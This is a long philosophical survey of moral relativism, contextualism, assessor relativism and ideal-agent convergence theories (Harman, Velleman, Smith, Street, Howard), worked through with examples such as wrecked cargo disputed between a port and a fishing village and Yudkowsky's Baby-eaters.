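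Even a value that nearly everyone in a society accepts may partly reflect unequal power. Gilbert Harman suggested that people regard the duty not to harm others as much stronger than the duty to help them because morality is a bargain between people of unequal wealth. A strong duty not to harm benefits the rich, while a strong duty to help would be expensive for them. Fricker thinks bargaining explains some of the politics of moral life but not moral argument, since people also argue on behalf of others and appeal to justice when they do. If Harman is even partly right, though, agreement between rich and poor on a rule doesn't show that they have equally good reasons to accept it.

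The general definition does fairly well here compared with a definition based on what a society approves of. Fricker suggests that the samurai might have been able to silence dissent in advance, if people didn't usually call their sword tests murder. There would then be little disapproval for a definition based on approval to take into account. But the passer-by has reason to inhibit the custom even if he doesn't dare to complain or has no word for what is wrong with it. If "we" are the people of medieval Japan, his reasons count along with the warriors'. The custom could still come out as good if there were enough samurai to outweigh everyone else on the road, or if the other travellers had grown up hoping to die by a fine sword.

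## What follows if moral claims are true only relative to a speaker or a society?

Some philosophers accept that "we" refers only to a particular group, so different groups can reach different moral verdicts. They have to explain how a claim that holds only for some people can still be true, and how it can bind anyone.

Suppose a storm wrecks a merchant ship between a port and a fishing village. The people of the port own ships and say it is wrong to keep cargo that washes ashore. The villagers own no ships, have always kept such cargo, and see nothing wrong with it. If each community's "we" refers only to itself, the general definition may make both right, since the port has reason to discourage keeping the cargo and the village has reason to encourage it.

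### Attitudes, agreements and ends

In the simplest version of subjectivism, a merchant who calls keeping the cargo wrong is reporting her own disapproval. Suikkanen describes two difficulties with this view, besides the problem of disagreement discussed below. First, people usually have some motivation to avoid what they think is wrong. Subjectivism explains this when the merchant is right about her own attitudes. But if she doesn't really disapprove, her belief is false and she has no such motivation, whereas in real life false moral beliefs seem to motivate people as much as true ones. Second, anything she stopped disapproving of would stop being wrong for her, even boiling babies alive. If wrongness depended instead on the attitudes of most people in the port, anything most of them stopped disapproving of would likewise stop being wrong for them.

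In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, explains that these agreements needn't be conscious and that different groups can reach different ones. On Harman's view, what a person ought to do depends on the motivating attitudes that such agreements have shaped.

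This limits whom one can blame. Harman imagined a contented employee of a criminal organisation, Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His employers send him to kill a bank manager. Harman thought we could call this man a criminal and an enemy, but would be misusing language if we said he ought not to kill the manager, because nothing he cares about gives him a reason not to. The encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)* adds that a moral demand also applies to someone who rejects it only out of ignorance. So a villager is bound to give back the cargo if he would do so on learning that its loss would ruin a sailor's family, but a villager who knows this and doesn't care may have no such obligation.

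Lomasky (1979), in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, discusses Harman's description of his relativism as "a soberly logical thesis". He thinks the oddity of some moral judgements can be explained without appealing to agreements. For example, telling a hired killer what he ought to do may sound odd because it is useless, even if it is true. Harman also gives up the judgement, which Fyfe and Finlay keep, that it is wrong of a remorseless killer to kill.

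In James Dreier's speaker relativism, the content of a moral judgement depends on the attitudes of the person making it, not those of the person judged. He argues in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) that accepting a moral judgement logically requires having a motivating reason, and that relativism best explains why. He compares moral words to "here", which has one rule of use but refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. The rule for "wrong" is roughly that it refers to whatever property the speaker's moral outlook condemns.

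Suikkanen illustrates this with Peter, a utilitarian, and Julia, who judges acts by what a virtuous person would do. When Peter says that eating meat is wrong, he is saying that it fails to maximise happiness, while Julia would be saying that a virtuous person wouldn't do it. Their attitudes determine which property "wrong" refers to, but neither of them is talking about those attitudes. Peter can therefore be mistaken about the effects of eating meat and still be motivated by his belief, because he cares about happiness. He can also say that boiling babies would be wrong even if he came to approve of it, because his present attitudes fix what "wrong" refers to.

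Finlay relates moral claims to ends, which speakers usually leave unstated. Keeping the cargo is bad relative to the end of returning it to its owners and good relative to the end of feeding the village through the winter. Both claims could be true whatever anyone thought of either end. *The error in the error theory* points out that a person can therefore consistently say that abortion is wrong and that its wrongness does not depend on what she cares about. Her concerns affect only whether its wrongness has any authority for her.

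Many people would reply that they mean their moral claims absolutely. Finlay doubts that this is as common as philosophers suppose, but he also thinks it wouldn't matter much if it were. For centuries, almost everyone thought water was an element, yet they still said many true things about it. People who wrongly believe that moral standards have absolute authority might likewise say true things about what those standards forbid. This is a good account of how their claims could be true, but someone who learned that cruelty was wrong only relative to certain ends might still feel that she had lost what mattered to her about its being wrong.

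### Limits on local codes

The views described so far could make almost any code correct for somebody. In David Copp's society-centred theory, set out in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), what is right for a society depends on the code it would rationally choose, given its needs and values. A society needs to survive, keep the peace among its members and get along with its neighbours. If the port stopped buying fish from people who kept its cargo, the village might rationally choose a code against keeping it, even though most villagers now approve of the practice. So a whole society can be mistaken about what is right for it. But it isn't obvious that a society's needs are those of all its members, since a village could be stable and peaceful under a code that gave orphans the worst of everything.

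David Wong argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that some limits on morality apply to every society. Moralities exist, he says, to help people cooperate and to guide them towards worthwhile lives, and some codes cannot do this, given what humans are like. An adequate morality has to include some norm of reciprocity, for example, and mustn't rely on falsehoods to justify itself to the people it governs. A code that tells orphans they deserve less because the sea god dislikes them would not be adequate. Wong thinks several moralities meet these requirements, including some that emphasise individual rights and others that emphasise a shared life.

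Such limits are compatible with relativism. Stojanovic notes that a relativist has to hold only that some moral claims are true relative to one morality and false relative to another. A relativist doesn't have to find a morality that permits genocide. Harman neither asserted nor denied that some moralities are objectively better than others. But Stojanovic thinks the most pressing question for relativists may be whether the limits are absolute. If they are, some moral questions have answers that hold everywhere. Otherwise, a society that rejects the limits can ask why it should meet a standard it doesn't share.

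### How a local norm guides action

A relativist also has to explain why anyone should obey a local code. Velleman (2015) points out in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that customs include rules about forks and hemlines, which people can be justified in ignoring. The relativist can't answer that everyone has a duty to follow local customs, because that duty would be universal.

Velleman begins his explanation with an example about asking for directions. If he is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York and a stranger tells him that Washington Square is straight ahead, he knows where to go. If the stranger says instead that it is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on a certain date, this helps him only if he knows that he is David Velleman and that it is noon on that date. The second answer states the same fact but leaves out the perspective that made the first one useful.

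He thinks moral claims work the same way. An anthropologist might write that a practice is "wrong for the Mbuti", a people of the Congo basin. When an Mbuti simply says that the practice is wrong, she means something like "wrong for us", but because she leaves the "us" unstated, her claim can guide the Mbuti.

Relative moral claims get their force from people's need for one another's company. To deal with one another, people have to understand one another quickly, which is much easier if everyone feels and acts roughly as their neighbours expect. Communities therefore settle on shared attitudes, and these determine what counts as a reason. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* gives the example of a community that admires the rich, where a woman's wealth is a reason to admire her. The fact that people there usually admire the rich is not a further reason, just as facing south is not part of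 the directions to Washington Square.

Velleman thinks there are limits to what communities could settle on, because humans everywhere dislike pain and separation and have to coordinate. He borrows an example from David Hume in which two people row a boat with one oar each. If either slacks off, the boat goes round in circles, so they have to settle on an effort that suits both. He infers that customs will tend towards mutual benefit and be recognisably moral, though some may also be appalling.

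The rowing example is less reassuring than he suggests, because a galley rowed by slaves also travels in a straight line. The need to coordinate favours some arrangement that everyone can follow, but when one side can force the other to comply, that arrangement may suit only the stronger side. Behaviour can also be easy to understand without being justified, as the greedy neighbour's is to the villagers.

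### Talking past one another

The main objection to these theories is that they make many moral disagreements disappear. If "wrong" means "wrong by our standards", the merchant says that keeping the cargo violates the port's standards and the villager says that it doesn't violate the village's, so both statements can be true. Suikkanen points out that, on the simpler theories, someone could even answer a moral claim by saying, "What you say is true but typing thank-you notes is not wrong!" But nobody talks like this, and when the villager says there is nothing wrong with keeping the cargo, the merchant takes him to be contradicting her.

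Adding reasons to the definition doesn't help if "we" still means only a local group. The merchant can agree that the village has reason to promote keeping cargo, and the villager can agree that the port has reason to discourage it, but they would still quarrel over the cargo.

Contextualists think the speaker's context settles which standard a moral claim refers to. Many of them reply that the quarrel is real but isn't about a fact. Charles Stevenson called this kind of conflict a disagreement in attitude. The merchant wants people to return cargo and the villager wants to keep it, and they can't both get what they want. Accepting a moral claim normally involves being motivated to act accordingly, so when one person calls an act wrong and another denies it, their motives will usually conflict.

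This explains why they argue, but it doesn't quite explain why each says that the other's claim is false. Two children who want the last slice of cake have conflicting desires too, but neither thinks that "I want it" is false when the other says it. A contextualist can answer that moral attitudes, unlike a desire for cake, are partly about other people's attitudes, since the merchant wants everyone, including the villager, to disapprove of keeping cargo. That makes the conflict more like an ordinary moral dispute, but the contextualist still has to treat "That's false" as a mistake or as a way of expressing opposition.

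Velleman accepts that communities often don't disagree about any proposition. On his account, the Kikuyu of Kenya may truly call female circumcision permissible while the Mbuti truly call it wrong. They have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women, but they don't disagree about whether a particular claim is true. He thinks communities may not even have the same list of possible actions, so members of one can have no opinion about a choice that members of another face every day. That is plausible for unfamiliar rituals but much less so for the cargo, since both communities know what it is to carry a crate home and keep it.

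### Truth relative to an assessor

John MacFarlane and Max Kölbel developed a view on which people with different moral standards can still disagree about the same claim. On this view, "keeping wrecked cargo is wrong" means the same thing in the port and the village, but whether it is true depends on the standard of the person assessing it. The merchant is correct by the port's standard when she calls it true, and the villager is correct by the village's standard when he calls it false.

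Stojanovic compares assessor relativism with one theory of tense. On that theory, the sentence "A man has landed on the Moon" always expresses the same content, which is false when evaluated at 1926 and true at 2016. Assessor relativists add that we also need a moral standard to evaluate a claim. We can then call the Victorians' claim that chastity is a virtue false by our standards, although it was true by theirs.

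Another argument for the view comes from a puzzle about advice, which Suikkanen reports from Niko Kolodny and MacFarlane. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, one miner dies. Assuming the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, an average of five die if the rescuers block one, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

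On one standard contextualist theory, we ought to do something only if we do it in all the best possibilities open to us. In the best possibilities, all ten miners survive because somebody guessed correctly and blocked their shaft, so the theory can't explain why the rescuers ought to block neither. An assessor relativist can say that "you ought to block neither shaft" is true relative to the rescuers' information and false relative to that of an adviser who knows the miners are in shaft A. When the adviser says, "No, block A", she is rejecting the same claim that the rescuers accepted. But contextualists can also explain the rescuers' decision by ranking actions by their expected results, so the case supports assessor relativism less clearly than it first seems to.

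Assessor relativism has trouble explaining what the shared claim is about. If the claim is about a relation to the speaker's standard, the view turns back into contextualism. If it is about a property the act has in itself, its truth can't vary with the assessor. Suikkanen thinks the most plausible answer is that believing the claim amounts to locating oneself. On this account, the merchant who believes that keeping cargo is wrong takes herself to be someone whose standard forbids it.

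Andy Egan applied a similar idea to Lewis's theory that values are what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. Stojanovic explains it with Inma and Tarek, who are judging a woman's decision to continue a pregnancy although her child will suffer terribly. If "we" refers to each speaker's own group, Inma's claim that the decision is wrong is about how her group would react, and Tarek's is about how his would. On Egan's version, both would be asserting the same property, that of being someone who would disapprove of the decision. Believing the claim means ascribing that property to oneself.

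The disagreement again seems to disappear. If Inma ascribes the property to herself and Tarek denies that he has it, both can be right, just as one person can truly think "I am hungry" while another truly thinks "I am not". Egan's defenders could say that a moral assertion also invites its hearers to ascribe the property to themselves, and that Tarek is refusing the invitation. This reply works fairly well between people who expect to react alike, but less well for the humans and Martians in Egan's objection to Lewis, who have no reason to expect this.

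Even if assessor relativists can make sense of moral disagreement, they have to explain why people learn from it. When the villager gives the merchant his reasons, she may begin to wonder whether she is wrong. But if each is right by their own standard, the difference between their standards gives her no reason to doubt her view. She can still learn from him if he knows something about the wreck that matters by her own standard, but many people hope for more than this from a moral argument.

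### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons's objection to treating "good" like "water" rests on a thought experiment from the early 1990s, which they adapted from one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers isn't H2O. Its inhabitants call that liquid "water", and if they say water isn't H2O, they aren't contradicting us.

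Some naturalists think that "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word, which is roughly the property their use responds to. *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord 1997) sets out Horgan and Timmons's challenge to this view. Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" as we do, to recommend actions, praise, blame and make decisions. In their example, our use of "right" responds to whether an act increases overall pleasure, while its use on Moral Twin Earth responds to whether the act conforms to certain socially accepted rules.

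Suppose the accepted rules on Moral Twin Earth require a village to turn strangers away from its well, although there is plenty of water. The inhabitants say this is right. We say it is wrong, because the strangers suffer and nobody gains much. If "right" worked like "water", we would both be speaking truly about different properties, and we could settle the matter by translating their word as "in accordance with the rules". Horgan and Timmons think we would instead translate it as "right" and tell them they were mistaken. They conclude that moral words have the same meaning when they play the same part in guiding action, even if people apply them to different things.

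The case is a problem for any definition that lets local facts determine what "good" refers to. Suppose "good" refers to whatever the speaker's society has reason to promote, and our society has reason to promote hospitality while theirs has reason to promote keeping strangers out. Then their word and ours refer to different things, and again there is no disagreement about the well. A general definition that counts everyone's reasons, including those of the strangers and of people on both planets, avoids this result. Everyone is then asking the same question, but we have to decide how to combine all those reasons.

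Sayre-McCord agrees with Horgan and Timmons about the translation but not about what explains it. He thinks moral words refer to moral kinds, which the best moral theory would identify, just as "water" refers to a kind that chemistry identifies. On his view, the translation depends on whether the Twin Earthers use "good" in response to things that really are good, even if those things have little in common from a scientist's point of view. On Earth, one person may judge institutions by whether they promote happiness and another by whether they distribute goods equally. Both can be talking about justice if they are responding, more or less successfully, to examples of it.

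As evidence, he considers hedonists, who think goodness is pleasure. If he is right, a convinced hedonist should say that the Twin Earthers aren't talking about goodness when they use "good" in response to something other than pleasure. He thinks people who find this hard to accept tend to reject hedonism. He also imagines a community that applies "justice" only to whatever follows its existing rules, none of which is even approximately just. He says these people aren't talking about justice, even if the word guides their behaviour. We would still oppose them, but our disagreement would then be a conflict of attitude.

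This answer preserves moral disagreement between communities only if there is a single best moral theory for them to be responding to. Sayre-McCord is optimistic that there is one, but admits that the lack of agreement about value is a problem. A relativist can't use his answer, because if each society has its own best theory, "good" may again refer to different kinds in different societies.

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, doubts that the intuition behind Moral Twin Earth is as firm as its proponents suppose. He isn't sure whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs would have been disagreeing over whether it was "permissible" to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice. He also thinks it would be good news if they weren't. If 50 communities all disagree with one another and none has better evidence, each has at most a 1 in 50 chance of being right. If they are using different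 concepts, their claims don't conflict, and each may be right about its own subject.

Dogramaci is not a relativist, however. He believes that torturing a pig for pleasure is wrong, whatever anyone thinks. Someone else's use of a different concept doesn't make this claim true only relative to a standard, just as the Twin Earthers' use of "water" doesn't make it only relatively true that rivers contain H2O. So if people with different moral concepts don't really disagree, that doesn't establish relativism, although relativists often treat this lack of disagreement as a consequence of their view. But if the concepts differ, people who defend human sacrifice may be making no mistake that we could point out to them.

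### People with two societies, and people who reject their own

In the story of the port and the village, everybody belongs to only one of the two. Velleman makes the same assumption about communities, and admits in a note that it is false but useful. Suppose a woman from the village works as a clerk in the port and finds a crate on the beach. If "wrong" means "wrong by the standards of the speaker's society", we need to know which society is hers before we can tell whether she may keep the crate. If she can choose, she will be tempted to pick whichever society permits it.

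Asking about the agent's society instead of the speaker's doesn't make this easier. In Suikkanen's example, whether it would be wrong for Andrew to carry a concealed handgun might depend on the attitudes of the American moral community. But Americans disagree about handguns, and Andrew may also belong to a church, a police force and a family of hunters. Dreier's theory avoids the problem of membership because it refers to the speaker's own outlook, though the clerk's outlook may be just as divided. Harman can say that the clerk has entered into both understandings. She may then have conflicting obligations, as people with two loyalties often do.

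Reformers are a harder case for theories based on what a society accepts. An abolitionist in a country where nearly everyone approves of slavery might say, "Our society approves of slavery, but slavery is wrong." If "wrong" means "what most of our society disapproves of", she has contradicted herself. Her claim that slavery is wrong becomes true only when she has persuaded enough people, and until then the slaveholders are right. But she wants to persuade people because she thinks slavery is already wrong.

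On Dreier's theory, the abolitionist can speak truly from the start, because "wrong" refers to what her own outlook condemns. But a slaveholder with a different outlook can also speak truly when he says slavery is permissible. On Copp's theory, the abolitionist may be right about the whole society if a rational choice of moral code would exclude slavery. The general definition can also support her, as long as the slaves' reasons count and the majority's don't outweigh them.

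Velleman has thought about dissenters more than most relativists have. In his example of a community that admires wealth, someone might say that everybody admires the wrong people. Her neighbours will ask what makes the rich so uninspiring, and she has to keep answering until she reaches attitudes that she and her neighbours share. Perhaps they all despise idleness, and her neighbours have failed to notice how idle the rich are. If she never reaches common ground, her attempt to justify herself fails. Someone who says, "Hell, I just don't admire her", doesn't need common ground, but hasn't offered a justification either.

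Velleman gives the same account of reform in a whole society. The Kikuyu may have reason to abandon female circumcision if it conflicts with other parts of their way of life, and outsiders can help by pointing out the conflict. If there is no conflict, he thinks Westerners are in no position to say that a Kikuyu mother has reason to spare her daughter. He does believe in a kind of progress, because people understand themselves and one another better under some ways of life than under others. But where a society ends up depends on where it began, so two societies could both progress and never agree.

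This account fits many successful reformers, who often accused their neighbours of ignoring principles those neighbours already held. It also leaves more room for criticism than Velleman's example suggests, since he thinks all humans are averse to pain, so any Kikuyu can understand the daughter's pain. But it makes the reformer's case depend on what her neighbours already care about. If they had consistently learned to care about the wrong things, she would have nothing to appeal to, though she might be the only person in the country who was right.

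### Williams's relativism of distance

Suikkanen points out that, if relativism is true, tolerance is right only for those whose own standards favour it, though people often hope that relativism will teach them to tolerate other societies. Bernard Williams had similarly complained in *Morality* (1972) that people who infer from relativism that it is wrong to condemn other societies use "wrong" in the non-relative sense they claim to have given up.

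Williams nevertheless thought there was some truth in relativism. In "The Truth in Relativism", a paper from the 1970s, and later in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguished real confrontations between ways of life from notional ones. A confrontation is real for a group if the other way of life is a real option for its members. This means they could live that way in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale, and could make sense of the change by comparing their new outlook with the old one.

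The life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is not a real option for anybody now. A man could buy a sword and study the samurai code, but without the lords, duties and society that gave them their meaning, he would only be acting the part. Williams called a confrontation with such an outlook "notional". He thought that in these cases we can recognize that the other values differ from ours, but there is no point in asking whether they are right. He called this the relativism of distance.

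Williams's relativism doesn't apply to the port and the village, because a villager can move to the port and take up its ways. Williams thought that nearly all confrontations between societies today are real, since people everywhere have to deal with one another. His relativism therefore applies mainly to the remote past, and it doesn't justify indifference to how any living society treats its members.

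Even there, he allowed a possible exception for justice. People in the past had their own ideas of justice, and some argued about whether their institutions were just, so modern criticism may continue an argument that had already begun. The exception is large, because slavery, human sacrifice and the samurai's sword tests are among the practices people most want to condemn, and all of them seem to raise questions of justice.

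Miranda Fricker has criticised the view on other grounds. She thinks historical distance can make blame inappropriate, because people may have had no way of reaching a moral idea their culture hadn't yet developed. But it doesn't follow that we should stop judging what they did. Whether a way of life is an option for us seems to matter only if moral judgement serves solely to help us choose how to live, and people also judge the past to understand what happened to its victims. We can say it was unjust to work slaves to death in the silver mines of ancient Athens without deciding how much to blame a particular Athenian, which would depend partly on whether he had ever heard anyone object.

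## Would all rational agents agree on what to promote?

The people of the port and the fishing village might quarrel less about wrecked cargo if they knew more about one another's lives and thought harder about what they want. If enough knowledge and reflection would bring any two communities to want the same things, "we" could mean everyone who reasons, and the definition would favour no society. The philosopher Michael Smith argued for such agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Thirty years later he gave up that argument, though he still thinks reason requires every agent to have certain desires.

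### Desires that survive criticism

Smith's theory relies on idealisation, which means counting the desires people would have if they were better informed and more coherent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates the central idea that a state of affairs is desirable if agents would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. People have normative reason to bring about whatever is desirable and within their power.

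One test is full information. An agent must be neither ignorant nor mistaken about what leads to what. A villager who wants a marsh drained because she thinks it causes fever would stop wanting this if she learned that the fever came from the well.

Her desires must also be coherent. If she cares far more about her children's health than about a new roof, she should want a clean well more than slates, provided she is equally confident that each would work. Following Bernard Williams, Smith adds that her desires are open to criticism if she doesn't now want something she would want after vividly imagining it.

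The third test is unity. Suppose she wants to help sick people on her street and on the next one, but has no desire to help those across the river. A general desire to help the sick would unify the first two desires and extend to the people across the river. In 1994 Smith thought this kind of reflection could create new basic desires and destroy old ones.

An agent who passed these tests would be an adviser, not a model to copy. A man who wants as much pleasure as possible in the long run might be tempted by a chocolate, although an apple would be better for him. His ideal self would eat the apple. But if the real man can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself very hard, and the pain would outweigh the benefit of choosing the apple, his ideal self would advise him to eat the chocolate.

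Two people could pass every test so far and still want different things. One person's desires might form a unified set around scholarship and another's around conquest. The scholar and the conqueror would then mean different things when they called something desirable. To exclude this kind of relativism, Smith added a convergence requirement, under which a desire counts only if everyone whose desires passed the other tests would share it.

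He meant every possible agent, not just everyone alive. If all actual people wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and the moral facts would be different in a world where everyone wanted something else. But convergence doesn't require people to behave alike. All ideal agents could agree that the beer at a shop gives people who like beer a reason to go there.

Smith had explained why he wanted so much agreement in a 1989 paper published alongside Lewis's. He was answering Philippa Foot, who had said that the citizens of besieged Leningrad weren't troubled by the thought that only their shared love of the city kept the Germans out. She asked why people who love justice should need anything more. Smith replied that a Leningrader knows he would have loved Berlin if he had grown up there, and doesn't think Berliners are making a mistake. But people who care about justice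 do think that someone who cares only for himself is making a mistake. If they couldn't offer a reason that would move every rational creature, Smith thought, their disapproval would be no more serious than his own dislike of people who constantly grin.

This fairly describes how many people regard justice. It doesn't show that they are right, as Smith recognised. He distinguished the claim that we think of moral requirements as requirements of reason from the claim that any such requirements exist.

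### Agents with other starting points

Williams, who tied people's reasons to their motives, doubted that reflection could move people so far from their starting motives. He counted any motive that a person could reach from his present beliefs and motives by a "sound deliberative route". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams explains this with his example of a man who wants gin and is about to drink petrol by mistake. The man doesn't want to put the glass down, but he would want to if he knew it held petrol, so he has a reason to put it down.

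Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. If a man knew all the facts and still had no motive for an act, a supposed reason for it could never explain his doing it, so Williams concluded that it wasn't a reason for him.

Most bank robbers want other people's love and admiration, so they could probably reason their way to not robbing banks. But a robber who wanted nothing like that might have no reason to stop, like Manson in Finlay's example.

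Williams's requirement doesn't rule out convergence. He allowed that Kant's theory could satisfy it, because Kant thought that anyone who deliberated correctly would recognise the demands of morality, whatever they wanted at the start. Williams and Smith therefore disagree mostly about whether people who start with different desires would reach the same conclusions if they deliberated correctly.

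The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values. One of her examples is an ideally coherent Caligula, who reflects perfectly and still wants to torture people for fun. Street thinks that such a person is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture. She thinks that if humans have many reasons in common, it is because they happen to share a nature.

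She has also defended a character invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on a Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones planning to make the Tuesday self suffer. If coherence concerns only the desires a person has at one time, he could still pass the test.

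It is harder to show that Caligula is coherent than to assert it. He presumably hates his own pain, and Smith could ask why a unified set of desires wouldn't include an aversion to pain in general. But Caligula could have an equally general desire that he be comfortable and everyone else suffer. The tests of information, coherence and unity don't seem to favour the general aversion over this desire. Because Smith's claim is about all possible agents, one coherent exception would refute it.

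### The Baby-eaters

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a whole species of exceptions in a science fiction story. His Baby-eaters are intelligent aliens who eat most of their young, although the young are conscious and suffer. Eating babies is central to the adults' idea of goodness, so they don't regard it as a sad necessity.

The adults' desires clearly give them motivating reasons. On a view like Street's, they also have normative reasons to eat their young, as long as the desires would survive reflection. The desires might not survive if the adults have never vividly imagined what their victims go through, or if they falsely believe that their society would collapse without the custom. But the desires could survive if the adults knew all the facts, had imagined the suffering in detail and had arranged everything else they care about around the practice.

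On Smith's 1994 theory, a desire gives someone a normative reason only if all idealised agents would share it. The Baby-eaters' desires would therefore still give them no normative reason, because idealised humans would presumably not want the young eaten. But if idealised Baby-eaters would go on wanting the young to be eaten, our desire to save them gives us no normative reason either.

Whether their desires give *us* any reason is a separate question. When readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the Baby-eaters in 2011, one said that knowing what the aliens want gave him no reason to eat babies. Another answered that it is a reason for the Baby-eaters, but no reason for us to let them do it. If reasons depend on the agent's own desires, the second reader seems right. We might have reason to humour the Baby-eaters to avoid a war, but that reason would come from our wish for peace. Fyfe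 could say that their desires are reasons that exist, but not reasons that we have.

The practice might not count as good even if "we" were the Baby-eaters themselves. They eat most of their young, so more of them die this way than grow up. If the young are old enough to want to live, most Baby-eaters ever born would probably oppose the practice.

### A dead end and another route

In 1994 Smith expected people's moral beliefs to converge as religion lost influence and people got better at critical thinking. He expected their desires to follow, because he thought that when people change their minds about what is desirable, their desires ought to change too.

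Smith now calls this route a dead end. He imagines two excellent moral philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises, finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires, but only Shinger's set is utilitarian.

To decide whether Shinger or Shcanlon is an ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises are credible. Smith can't say that credible premises are those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because on his theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners would want. In 1994 he blamed failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits he couldn't identify either without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have. This case is more damaging than that of the Baby-eaters in one respect, since Shinger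 and Shcanlon are well-informed humans who have read the same books.

Smith's new argument begins with agency instead of anybody's moral beliefs. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he says that some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A parasite gets its food from a host, for example, so a good parasite is one that does this successfully. He thinks agents are also such a kind. They act on their desires and on beliefs about how to satisfy them, and the best agents would do what they have most normative reason to do. They would do this without depending on luck, and would also do it in circumstances they never actually meet.

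Philosophers disagree about what agents have reason to do. In comparing their theories, Smith prefers a theory that explains at least as much as its rival while assuming less, and one on which ideal agents more robustly do what they have reason to do.

He applies this to a Humean theory, on which ideal agents have self-control, know how to get what they want and have coherent, unified desires, but can want anything. Such an agent is vulnerable to himself, because he may now have reason to frustrate what he will want later, as Parfit's man does before a Tuesday. He is also vulnerable to other people, who may prevent him from doing what he has reason to do unless their desires happen to fit with his, he is strong enough to dominate them, or he never meets them.

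Smith therefore proposes that an ideal agent must have two further desires, which he calls, for short, desires to help and not to interfere. The first is that everyone have the capacities to satisfy their desires and to learn how to do so. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that person's aims require interfering with someone else. Smith adds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one of them lost the desire not to interfere, he would be open to criticism and could use self-control to hold back anyway. Each agent would then be safer from his own earlier selves and from his neighbours, and Smith concludes that this theory is better than the Humean one.

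If he is right, every possible agent has reason to help and not to interfere, whatever else it wants. In 1994 he hoped for much wider agreement. He now thinks it was a mistake to require agreement about everything desirable, because people should be free to choose between, say, scholarship and sailing according to the desires they happen to have. On his view, only the reasons to help and not to interfere are moral reasons, and an act is wrong if there is a decisive moral reason against it. A Baby-eater who kills its child ends the child's chance of getting anything the child wants, so the Baby-eater presumably acts wrongly, however coherent its desires are. We would also have no moral reason to leave the Baby-eater alone, since it can get what it wants only by interfering with the child.

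Smith admits that these reasons are vague and that people may need social rules to settle how much weight each has. More seriously, robustness seems an odd test for a theory of reasons. A theory on which agents have reason only to sit still would pass it, because ideal agents would hardly ever fail to do so. Smith could reject that theory for explaining too little, but it presumably falls short by not explaining why people have reason to look after themselves and one another. Anyone who takes for granted that people have such reasons is no longer arguing from the bare idea of an agent.

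A Baby-eater could also agree that it is a poor specimen of an agent and ask why it should care. Smith would answer that what it has reason to do is simply what its ideal counterpart would want it to do. That answer is only as good as the argument for including the two extra desires, and Smith says he has not yet shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

### Two parents and one life-preserver

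Ideal agents might agree and still not have a common aim. In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, a reply in the same journal issue, Nathan Howard (2024) observes that two runners who both want to win the race want incompatible things, because each wants the victory for himself.

Howard thinks this is a problem for *The Moral Problem* (1994), where Smith accepted that a parent may have a special reason to save her own drowning child, even if she could save two strangers instead. Howard imagines two parents on a beach, each with a child in the water, and only one life-preserver. On the book's theory, what is desirable is the same for everyone. If it is equally desirable to save either child, neither parent has a special reason to save her own. If it is more desirable to save one of them, the other child's parent has no special reason to save hers.

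He suggests that a first-person aim can be desirable. The aim "that I save my child" differs from the aim "that Nathan Howard saves his child", even though the same rescue would achieve both, just as someone can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent. The first aim is worth pursuing without qualification, but only Howard can have it. He can therefore say that each parent has a special reason, and that neither has to give up the life-preserver because of the other's reason.

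Howard concedes that colleagues find this odd, since it seems to make the value of a rescue depend on how somebody thinks of it. It lets ideal agents agree about which aims are worthwhile, but the parents would still struggle over the life-preserver. Ideal agents can also conflict on Smith's newer theory, because each wants that he *himself* not interfere. If he could prevent two kidnappings by committing one, this desire would count against doing so, although his desire to help might count in favour. So even if "we" are all rational agents with the same kind of reason, there may be no single outcome that we all have reason to promote.

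### If agents would not agree

Suppose Street is right and some possible agents would keep their strange desires through any amount of reflection. By Smith's 1994 definition, something isn't desirable if even one of these agents wouldn't want it. The agent wouldn't have to exist, so if a coherent Baby-eater is even possible, the children's survival isn't desirable. If agents could differ in this way about everything, there would be no moral truths of the kind Smith was looking for. Smith finds it unsurprising that some philosophers, such as Richard Joyce, drew a conclusion like this.

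Smith now defines a permissible act as one that isn't wrong. If no agent had any moral reasons, his definitions would therefore make every act permissible, including eating children, which is hard to accept.

The alternative is to stop requiring that all rational agents agree, and to accept several sets of moral truths. A human who calls eating children wrong would be speaking truly about what humans have reason to inhibit, and a Baby-eater who calls it right might be speaking truly about what the adults of its own species have reason to promote. Lewis had roughly this in mind when he described the commitment as relative only "if need be".

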